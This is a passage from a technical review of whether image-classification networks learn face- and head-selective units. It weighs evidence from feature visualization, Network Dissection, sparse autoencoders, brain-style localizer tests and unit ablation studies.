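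*Branch Specialization* (2021), by Voss and colleagues, suggests how detectors for parts of a face arise. In mixed3b, one group of 96 of the 480 channels contains all 30 curve-related channels and a disproportionate share of the eye and fur detectors. Many of the eye and fur detectors use some of the same components as the curve channels.

Dog-head detectors are only a partial example of a network learning to detect something it was not trained to recognise. ImageNet has about a hundred dog breeds among its categories, so training rewards a network for telling dogs apart, even though no category is "head". Human faces are a better example. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes unit 483 of InceptionV1 as a generic person detector. The unit responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. It therefore depends on how a photographed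 face looks, unlike the human neurons that respond to photographs of one actress, sketches of her and her written name.

Some face-responsive channels also respond to unrelated things. Channel 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues argue that these are separate responses and not a response to a subtle feature that cats and cars share, because the synthesised pictures separately show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Elsewhere in the network, they found a channel that responds only to cars. The next layer spreads the car information over several channels that mainly respond to dogs. They suggest that the network saves channels this way, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. If so, a dog-face channel's response to flowers may be part of how the network stores information and not a fault.

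### How reliable the synthesised pictures are

A synthesised picture can suggest that a unit responds to faces when it responds only to a texture. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in mixed4a whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then computed several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they all had fur in common. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

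Here the photographs showed that the synthesised picture was misleading, while for channel 2 the synthesised pictures revealed something that the top photographs did not show. Rewarding differences between synthesised pictures can make unrelated details appear in them. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of eyes, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence of a face unit.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports synthesised pictures for a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. All the runs for the fusiform face area gave face-like pictures, but the most face-like one did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing an example by eye from several runs. This gives better illustrations, but someone who expects faces and picks the most face-like picture will make the evidence look stronger than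 it is.

Agreement between viewers also doesn't establish what a unit detects. Gale and colleagues found a channel that looked like a dog detector to every viewer but had its highest average activation for monitors.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthesised pictures in the same way as photographs. They used InceptionV1's output units, because each has a known category. For each category, they compared the synthesised picture's activations with those of the photographs in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

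For roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. So a synthesised picture can strongly activate the "cat" output while taking a largely different route through the network from photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

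This is a serious result, but it covers only the output units of one network and one way of making the pictures. A picture made for a face channel in the middle of the network might do better or worse on the same test. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised pictures are thoroughly misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

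They also proved that the pictures cannot guarantee much about how a unit responds to other images. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. An invented example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why this is not enough:

- Unit A computes 0.9 × (first pixel) + 0.1 × (second pixel).
- Unit B computes 0.1 × (first pixel) + 0.9 × (second pixel).

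Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so perfect synthesised pictures of them would be identical. But when only the first pixel is 1, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. The proofs of Geirhos and colleagues cover much more complicated functions, including trained neural networks. For these, nobody can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation from the pictures alone than a guess halfway between its minimum and maximum.

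The proofs rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that the pictures are usually wrong. Knowing something else about the unit helps. For instance, if its activation can change only slowly as the image changes, a researcher can use the pictures to tell whether a new image will give a value nearer the maximum or the minimum.

### What defenders of the method rely on

Three years before this criticism, Olah and colleagues had defended using synthesised pictures together with real photographs. In their view, synthesis shows that something causes the unit to respond, while real photographs show how the network uses the unit in practice and whether anything else activates it. They consider the two together quite strong evidence.

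For channels that respond to curves, they added five more tests. They drew artificial curves, rotated photographs to see when the response faded, traced how earlier layers build the channel, checked how later layers use it, and set weights by hand to make a working replacement. Some of these tests take much more effort for a head or a face. Instead of drawing artificial dog heads, they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model from different angles. They expect the last three tests, which rely on the weights between channels, to stay easy. They acknowledge that many researchers are sceptical about high-level features such as faces. They also acknowledge that even all seven tests could miss a rare second trigger. The flowers that activated channel 2 were a trigger of this kind.

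Another argument for synthesis comes from brain research. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports using synthesised pictures to change people's brain responses, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging. Pictures that merely exploited quirks of an artificial network would be unlikely to work on a brain. However, this doesn't show that the artificial network processes synthesised pictures in the same way as photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues had questioned.

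The two sides disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, including real images. By that standard, synthesised pictures are a good way to find a candidate face unit, but confirming it requires a separate test on faces and non-faces. Testing candidates one by one is slow, however. Olah and colleagues say their views are based on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons.

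## Surveys of whole layers for units and directions that match people and faces

In a survey, researchers apply the same procedure to every channel in a layer, without first picking out promising ones, and report on all of them. This shows how common face-responsive channels are, which a single example cannot do.

### A scene network with nine channels for people

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, surveyed a network with the same architecture as AlexNet. They had trained it on 2.4 million photographs to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, auditorium and art gallery, and it was correct half the time. The labels named only places and did not identify anything in them, such as the bed in a bedroom or the people in an auditorium.

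The researchers ran about 200,000 photographs through the network and collected the ones that activated each channel most. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small square covered in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the part that mattered was typically about 72 pixels across, although a unit there can receive input from a region 195 pixels across. They then used these measurements to crop each photograph to the relevant region.

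They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe what the 60 strongest pictures for each channel had in common. The workers also marked any pictures that did not fit and classified the shared feature, from simple colours up to whole scenes. The share of pictures that fitted is the channel's precision. About 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the researchers analysed the meanings of those. Because the workers could write anything, this survey, unlike the search for the cat neuron, could turn up categories the researchers had not thought of.

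Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional stage, nine responded to people, 15 to buildings and six to lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. Each of the nine responded most strongly to people at a particular size or doing a particular thing. In the same architecture trained on ImageNet, 15 channels responded to dogs, and workers labelled other channels "person", "head", "face" and "human face".

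Zhou and colleagues also looked at why some objects had more channels than others. The number of channels for an object correlated with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scene photographs (0.54), but it correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best clue (0.84). This pattern holds across object types and doesn't establish that any particular person channel helped the network name scenes.

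The workers' labels have the same weakness as any list of top images, but the researchers also tested channels on photographs in which every object had been outlined by hand. They scored the channels by the area under a precision–recall curve, the kind of measure Coates and colleagues had used for faces. The scores were 81.1% for beds, 47.2% for buildings and 12.7% for wardrobes. Evidently, people can find a channel easy to name even when it detects the named object poorly.

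### How Network Dissection labels a channel

Paying people to look at every channel becomes expensive for larger networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used Broden instead of paid workers. Broden is a collection of photographs with 1,197 kinds of label for colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For instance, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

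Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe the procedure in full. For each channel, the program does the following:

1. Run the Broden photographs through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the photograph and mark every pixel where the value reaches the threshold.
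4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry a given label, using the formula below, and repeat this for every label.
5. Keep the label with the highest score, and call the channel a detector for it if the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

The program sums the pixels over all the relevant photographs before dividing. A score of 1 would mean that the marked and labelled areas coincide exactly.

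As an invented example, suppose the photographs contain a million pixels in total, of which the channel marks 5,000 (0.5%) and heads cover 10,000 (1%). An overlap of 577 pixels gives 577 / (5,000 + 10,000 − 577), which is almost exactly 0.04. The channel would pass as a head detector even though 88% of the area it marks is outside heads and it leaves 94% of the head area unmarked.

The cut-off is still well above chance. If the channel marked pixels at random, about 50 of them would fall on heads, for a score of 0.003. How lenient 0.04 is also depends on how much of the photographs the labelled thing covers:

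| Share of all pixels with the label | Overlap needed for 0.04 | Share of marked area that is correct | Share of labelled area found | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 231 pixels | 5% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 577 pixels | 12% | 6% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 4,038 pixels | 81% | 4% | 0.05 |

A channel marks too few pixels to cover much of something as large as a wall, so it has to be quite accurate to pass. For something the size of a head, a channel can pass even if it is wrong most of the time. For very small parts, passing can be impossible. If eyes covered only 0.01% of the pixels, even a perfect eye channel would fail, because the highest possible score would be 0.02.

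Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, which was its main purpose. Passing it is weaker evidence that a particular network has a head detector, unless the channel scores much higher. The channels Bau and colleagues show as examples for houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes score between 0.058 and 0.293. In the invented example, a score of 0.293 would mean that 68% of the marked area was on heads.

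The researchers also checked the automatic labels against people's judgement. Raters saw 15 pictures with areas highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. For channels in Conv5 that people could interpret, 91% of votes accepted a description written by another person and 71% accepted the automatic label.

Some disagreements are about how specific a label should be. Workers in the 2015 survey labelled channel 138 of the scene network "person", while Bau and colleagues present channel 138 of an AlexNet trained on the same scene collection as a channel for heads. The two networks are presumably the same, because channels 13 and 53 respond to lamps and stairs in both. If so, at least one of the nine "person" channels may respond mainly to the head, including the face.

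### Heads and people by training task

Network Dissection made it practical to compare networks trained on very different tasks. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 12 self-supervised networks, most of them based on AlexNet. The table combines their results with those of the 2015 survey.

| Training task | Human labels | Channels for people or their parts |
|---|---|---|
| Naming scenes | Scene names | Nine for people, at least one of which matches heads |
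| Naming ImageNet objects | Object names | Some that workers called "person", "head", "face" or "human face" |
| Putting the shuffled pieces of a picture in order | None | Heads |
| Adding colour to greyscale photographs | None | Heads |

A network trained to predict the sound that goes with a video frame also developed some channels for objects and parts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars may help with that task. The self-supervised networks generally had many texture channels and relatively few object channels. Head channels can form without any labels, but training on a large labelled collection produced a much wider range of object channels.

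In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the channels that detected whole objects, rather than parts such as heads, in the last convolutional layer. AlexNet had 49 when trained on ImageNet and 81 when trained on scenes. ResNet-152, a much deeper network with 2,048 channels in that layer, had 858 when trained on ImageNet and 774 when trained on scenes. "Person" was among the objects detected in all four networks.

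They also trained a simple classifier to recognise human actions from the activations of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-152. For "walking the dog", the three channels with the largest weights were two dog channels and a person channel. The person channel therefore carries information that a new classifier can use, but this doesn't show that ResNet-152 itself used the channel to classify ImageNet objects. Researchers can test that more directly by switching channels off.

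A channel's label can also change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene network on ImageNet, one channel went from matching hair to matching dogs early on. Only 135 of the 256 channels in Conv5 kept their original label.

Network Dissection looks only at convolutional layers. In 2018, Malakhova, in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, also included the fully connected layers of VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. She collected pictures of faces, dogs, cars and objects that happen to look like faces, such as clouds. For each filter, she took the highest activation in each picture, rescaled these values to run from 0 to 1, and calculated

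selectivity = (sum of activations for one category) / (sum of activations for all categories)

Most of the face-selective units were in the fully connected layers, partly because those layers are larger. The two hidden ones have 4,096 units each, while no convolutional layer has more than 512 channels. The last few convolutional layers had a substantial proportion of category-selective filters, with more for dogs than for faces. Malakhova had expected this because ImageNet has many dog categories. She reports the share of filters in each layer but not the total number of face filters.

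Her cut-off for counting a filter as selective was 0.01. By the printed formula, a filter that responds equally to four equally large categories scores 0.25, so nearly every filter would count as selective for every category. Either the cut-off was extremely loose or the paper leaves out a step. The finding that VGG16 has more dog filters than face filters is plausible and fits the other surveys, but the proportions are not a reliable measure of how many filters prefer faces.

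### Whether these channels deserve to be called detectors

Gale and colleagues also tested channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors. As with the AlexNet units discussed earlier, they found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and they concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

Gale and colleagues compare AlexNet with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These networks had been trained to recall lists of words, and some of their units responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. The researchers who found these units argued that the network needed them to hold several words in memory without blending them. Gale and colleagues found no units nearly as selective in AlexNet.

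The 2015 survey could partly explain low hit rates for "person", but not high rates of false alarms. If nine channels respond to people and each prefers a different size or activity, any one of them will miss most people, even if it reliably detects the kind it prefers. For example, a channel for close-up heads should not respond to a distant crowd. Its low hit rate would then mean that "person" is too broad a category for that channel.

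Some of the false alarms may come from the labels. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a picture of a dog in front of a monitor may be labelled "monitor", and a dog channel's response to it would then count as a false alarm. Face channels would have the same problem on ImageNet, and the 2012 face neuron may have had it too. A fair test needs photographs with the faces marked, and Broden has such labels for people and their parts.

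The two groups also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely a channel matches a concept that people have a word for, and they say that their score does not measure how well a layer can tell things apart. But the 2015 paper claimed to have found "reliable object detectors", and a score of 0.04 is too low to support the word "reliable". Gale and colleagues have the stronger argument about what to call these channels. Their results do not refute the more modest claim that some channels respond to people or heads far more than chance would predict.

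### Channels with several triggers

Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each channel, which can hide a second thing the channel responds to. Bau and colleagues show channel 759 in a layer of GoogLeNet as one of their examples for aeroplanes, with a score of 0.144. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues note that the same channel responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets, and that channel 225 responds to both horses and dogs. Jets and ellipsoids share a smooth white shape, but other combinations, such as the dog faces and flowers that activated one AlexNet channel, have no obvious link.

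Polysemantic units respond to several distinct things. A common explanation is superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* as a network representing more features than it has units. The network can do this by giving each feature its own combination of units. This combination is called a direction because a layer's activations can be treated as coordinates in a space with one axis per unit.

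Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 for faces and for cars, and unit B has an activation of 1 for faces and for clocks. Neither unit is specific to faces, but A + B is 2 for a face and 1 for a car or a clock, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum separates faces from the other two. Two units can represent three features this way. This fails if a car and a clock appear together, because their sum is also 2, so it works best when few of the features are present at once.

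If features were spread arbitrarily over units, single channels would be no easier to interpret than random combinations of channels. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet by applying a random rotation, which replaces the 256 channels with 256 mixtures of them and loses no information. The number of different concepts that Network Dissection matched fell by 80%. After the researchers retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it, so a network can still use the rotated channels.

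The random mixture that best matched heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single channel. Someone looking only at the top images would have missed the difference.

The rotation experiment shows that single channels match human concepts better than random directions do, but not that they are the best directions available. A carefully chosen combination of channels might respond more selectively to faces than any single channel does.

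### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for finding such combinations is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Let h be the list of activations in one layer for a given image or part of an image. Leaving out constant terms, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Eh)

and then rebuilds the activations as Dz. E and D are tables of weights, and z is a new list of numbers called features. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

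‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The training loss combines a reconstruction error with a penalty on activity, as in the 2012 YouTube network, but the input is a network's activations instead of video frames. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives a version of this loss for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers.

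There are usually many more features than units, so the autoencoder can separate things that share a unit. Each column of D is the direction for one feature. Because the training uses no labels, researchers still have to work out what each feature responds to. They often do this by looking at the images that activate it most, which raises the same difficulties of interpretation as before, now for thousands of features per layer.

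### Face features in recent vision models

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, used brain recordings to choose which features to examine. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision models, including two versions of CLIP, an ImageNet-trained transformer and the transformer DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, so a typical transformer layer with 768 dimensions had 12,288 features.

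The brain data came from eight people who had looked at thousands of everyday photographs in a scanner. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, Mao and colleagues searched for the feature whose activation across the same photographs was most similar to the voxel's response. They measured similarity with cosine similarity, which here works like a correlation. For CLIP's transformer, the best match averaged 0.23 across the voxels they studied, which covered several visual regions. This similarity is modest but probably not due to chance, because with 9,000 photographs even the best of 12,288 unrelated features would usually stay below about 0.05.

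The researchers then took the features in CLIP's last layer that best matched the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds preferentially to faces, and found their top five images in two photograph collections. These images showed faces, while the top images for features matched to other regions showed bodies, scenes, words or food.

This is more convincing than browsing because the brain data determined which features to examine before anyone looked at the pictures. Of the two image collections, only Broden is a fully independent check, since COCO also supplied the photographs for the brain experiment. But five top images per feature do not show how often it responds to other things. CLIP also learned from captions, which can mention people and faces, so its face features are weaker evidence of an unspecified capability than a head channel in a network that learned to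 colour photographs.

Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, avoid the caption problem by studying networks trained on ImageNet, some with labels and some self-supervised. They included AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their method arranges the activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and approximates it as

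activations ≈ (response of each component to each image) × (weight of each unit in each component)

The two smaller tables cannot contain negative numbers, so components can only add to one another. The researchers used 20 components, far fewer than the features of a sparse autoencoder, and repeated the calculation 50 times because its result depends partly on chance.

The trained networks had components for faces, scenes, words and various animals, while networks with random weights had components only for low-level features. Neither the architecture nor the training objective made a notable difference. A face component is a pattern across many units, so it can exist even if no single unit is very selective.

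Marvi and colleagues applied the same method to brain recordings, where the face component's response had a correlation of 0.80 with online raters' judgements of how prominent faces were in each picture. They describe the network components from the pictures that activated them most and least, and give no comparable figure. They also say that visual similarity dominates the network components, so a "face" component may partly respond to other visual features that the photographs share.

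### How researchers check what a feature means

A feature's apparent meaning can depend on the pictures used to test it. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) studied a network made up of several smaller networks, one of which seemed to prefer deer when tested on pictures from only 10 categories. When they tested it on 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, the preference turned out to be for grainy texture. Conclusions drawn from Malakhova's test pictures, which cover only four categories, could be mistaken in the same way.

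Chiaburu and colleagues tried to measure how explainable a feature is. A captioning model first describes each part of the test images. A language model takes the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and generates an explanation. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the activations for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For a face feature, the explanation "human faces" would score well only if the activation was high where there were faces and low elsewhere.

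They validated the score in a user study and compared it with the usual measures for sparse autoencoders, such as reconstruction error and the number of active features. Those measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. An autoencoder can therefore do well on its training objective and still have features that people can't interpret. The experiments used photographs of birds and common objects, so they don't show whether face features are easier or harder to explain than others.

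Another check is to change a feature and observe the effect. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats this as a requirement, along with explanations that people can understand and test in controlled experiments. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such test on a picture of a girl eating a cookie. When the "chocolate" direction was removed from only the patches that showed the cookie, the model's description changed from a chocolate cookie to a sandwich.

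That experiment used DINOv2, where the changes stayed local. With CLIP, changing selected patches often had no effect, and changing all of them made the model describe things that were not in the picture, including a person in a blue jacket. The face features that Mao and colleagues illustrate come from CLIP, so changing patches may not work well as a way to confirm them.

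## Localizer tests from brain research and the effect of switching units off

Brain researchers use a standard test, called a localizer, to find face-selective areas of the cortex. A volunteer in a scanner looks at pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and the researchers mark the small blocks of tissue, or voxels, that respond most to the faces. Researchers can run the same pictures through a network and identify its face-selective units by a fixed rule, rather than by someone's impression of the images that activate each unit most. They can then switch the whole group off to see what depends on it, or compare it with the brain.

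### How a localizer works on a network

A widely used set of pictures, known as fLoc, has 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus 144 scrambled pictures. The procedure for a network usually goes like this:

1. Run the pictures through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. For each unit, use a t-test to compare the activations for faces with those for each other category separately, so that an average cannot hide a close rival such as bodies.
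3. Keep only the units that pass every comparison.
4. Run a different set of pictures through the network and check that these units still prefer faces.

The t value shows how confident one can be that two averages really differ. For two categories with 288 pictures each and a similar spread of activations,

t = d′ × √(288 / 2) = 12 × d′

where d′ is the difference between the averages divided by the spread. A threshold of t > 7 therefore requires a d′ above 0.58. A unit with no real preference would pass a single comparison at this level less than once in 100 billion attempts. But if the activations follow a bell curve, a unit that only just passes still responds less to a random face than to a random picture from the other category about a third of the time. A strict threshold makes it nearly certain that the preference exists, but the preference can still be moderate.

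The check on new pictures matters because the objects in fLoc are all cars or guitars. A unit that responds to anything pale and round could respond more strongly to faces than to these objects without being particularly selective for faces.

### Face units in a self-supervised AlexNet

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied this procedure to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs with Barlow Twins, a method that uses no labels or categories. Barlow Twins makes two altered copies of each photograph and compares the network's outputs for them across a batch of photographs. It pushes the correlation between each output for one copy and the same output for the other copy towards 1, and the correlations between different outputs towards 0. The outputs should therefore stay the same when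 only the cropping, say, changes, and no two outputs should carry the same information.

The researchers found face-selective units in every layer, along with separate groups for bodies, scenes and words. They counted units rather than channels. The share of selective units and the strength of their preferences both increased with depth. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for one of the four categories. The face units had an average t value of 9.3, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8.

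Prince and colleagues checked the units with 400 colour pictures of a much wider range of objects, and the units kept their preferences. They also tried a different selection rule, which required a unit's average response to faces to be at least twice its response to each other category, and the units it picked out behaved very similarly. They found face units in an AlexNet trained with a different self-supervised method and in one trained on the ImageNet labels too. Training method therefore doesn't seem to matter much, at least among methods that require a network to tell many photographs or categories apart.

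### What the network could no longer recognise

Prince and colleagues then set the activations of all the face-selective units to zero, from the first layer to the last hidden one. A network trained without labels does not output categories, so they had already added a readout to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They trained the readout without changing the network. A penalty on the readout's weights drove 85% of them close to zero, so each category depended on a small subset of the units. Before any units were set to zero, the correct category was among the readout's top five for 61.5% of photographs.

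ImageNet has no face category, so the effect of switching off the face units appeared in other categories. Accuracy fell most for several dog breeds and for categories such as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs contain people. In the ten worst-affected categories, top-five accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Switching off the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points.

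These ten categories are the most extreme 1%, so the 53-point loss is far from typical. The researchers chose the categories using half of the test photographs and measured the losses on the other half, so the figure does not just reflect picking categories whose losses were large by chance. When they switched off random groups of the same number of units, the losses varied little from one category to another.

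This kind of evidence was missing for the face channel that Yosinski and colleagues had watched on a webcam. They had guessed that a network learns to detect faces because a face helps it choose a label for something else. The losses for "seat belt" and "cradle" suggest that a face can serve as a clue in this way. But Prince and colleagues tested a network that had learned without labels, so it was the readout that had learned to use the clue. The experiment doesn't show that the face units helped with the network's own task of matching altered copies.

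Categories that activated the face units more strongly before the ablation tended to lose more accuracy afterwards, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and change in accuracy. Some relationship of this kind is unavoidable, because setting the face units to zero changes nothing for a photograph that already leaves them all at zero. The correlation was close to zero for random groups of units, but those groups also produced little variation in the losses. It is more informative to look at which categories lost accuracy, since the researchers could not have predicted that from the method alone.

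In another experiment, Prince and colleagues switched off only the face units in the first five layers, and the sixth layer's response to faces dropped sharply relative to its response to other categories. Face units in later layers therefore depend on those in earlier layers. This result doesn't involve the readout.

### Why earlier ablation studies disagreed

Six years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had cast doubt on whether selective units matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they found that a channel's selectivity for a labelled class was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, removing more selective channels even tended to reduce accuracy less, with a correlation of −0.43. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was no relationship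 in later layers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on individual categories falls sharply. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a Conv5 channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 categories, a 23-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that category by 50 points.

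For more than half of the Conv5 channels, switching off the channel lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a channel's selectivity does not predict its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest loss in any single category. The two studies are therefore compatible. The bed channel closely parallels a face unit, because the training labels named scenes, not beds.

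Small groups of channels can account for most of a network's ability to recognise a category. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this on the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. They measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

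| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern was much the same for the other scenes, where removing the 20 most important channels lowered accuracy to 53.0% on average. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so chance in the ranking does not explain it.

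They selected channels by how much damage removing them caused, then looked at what the channels responded to. Prince and colleagues first found the face units with a localizer, then measured the damage from removing them. Their approach is a better test of a claim about face units, because they didn't choose the units for the damage that removing them would cause.

### What ablation can and cannot show

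If performance drops after ablation, the network relied on the units, but not necessarily to detect faces. With the dog breeds, for example, a unit that passes a localizer for human faces may also respond to eyes, fur or rounded shapes, and the readout may use those features to tell breeds apart. "Face-selective" means only that the unit responded more to faces than to the other categories in the localizer, none of which contained dogs. Researchers could test whether the faces themselves matter by covering the faces in photographs of cradles and checking whether ablation then causes a smaller drop in performance.

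A model that can classify pictures as faces allows a more direct test. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, fine-tuned a pretrained model for images, sound and text so that units with similar responses lie close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in its vision layers, its ability to classify faces fell almost to zero, while its ability to classify bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. When they increased the activity of 15% of the face units, the model classified nearly every picture as a face. This is strong evidence that the model uses these units to detect faces. But the model had already learned from text, which can mention faces, so it is not an example of face units forming without anyone specifying them.

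It is also hard to interpret a result where removing a unit causes no loss, because other units may carry the same information. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 for a dog's face, and the next layer responds if their sum is at least 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both abolishes the response. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests such redundancy as one reason studies that removed one unit at a time reached conflicting conclusions. Prince and colleagues avoided much of the problem by removing all the face units together.

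Prince and colleagues and Bau and colleagues both measured their classifiers' accuracy after switching units off, without retraining the networks. Their results therefore show what the networks relied on at that moment. A little further training might have let other units restore some of the lost accuracy.

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. The networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. These results concern selectivity for labelled classes,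 so they make it plausible, but don't show, that an ImageNet network could do equally well without face units.

### Predicting the brain's response to photographs

Prince and colleagues also tested whether their face units behave like the face-selective regions of the human brain. They used scans of eight people who viewed thousands of everyday photographs. For each voxel in a face-selective region, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's face units to the voxel's responses. They then used these sums to predict the responses to 515 other photographs.

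The regression allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero. With ordinary regression, which permits negative weights, the scene units could predict a face region fairly well, because a voxel that prefers faces tends to respond weakly to scenes. A good prediction would then have been weak evidence that the units and the voxels prefer the same things.

Responses predicted from the self-supervised network's face units had an average correlation of 0.58 with measured responses in part of the fusiform face area (FFA). An AlexNet trained only to tell 3,372 people apart reached 0.32, even though its predictions could draw on every unit in a layer. Units from a network with random weights also did worse than the self-supervised face units. So training on varied photographs gave a better match to this region than training on faces alone.

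But the test favoured networks with varied training. Everyday photographs differ mostly in what they show, such as a person, a street or a meal, and only a small part of the variation is between one face and another. A network trained only on faces never had to separate faces from streets. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the models predict differences between individual faces. They expect that self-supervised training on many faces and many objects would handle both kinds of difference.

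### Eight networks and forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, asked whether face units share the FFA's known quirks as well as its preference for faces. They tested eight ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet by a different self-supervised method. Candidate face units had to respond more to faces than to objects and more to faces than to scenes (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The researchers then checked these units on two more image sets, fLoc and the colour set that Prince and colleagues had used.

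In the last layer they examined, 3.6% of the units were face-selective, and as a group they responded more to faces than to every other category in both sets. The check used the average over all the candidates, so some individual units may have failed it. Candidates from earlier layers or from an untrained network did not keep their preference even as a group. This raises doubt about the early-layer units that Prince and colleagues included in their ablation. However, when they switched off only the sixth layer's face units, the relationship between activation and loss was just as strong, so their main result doesn't depend on the early layers.

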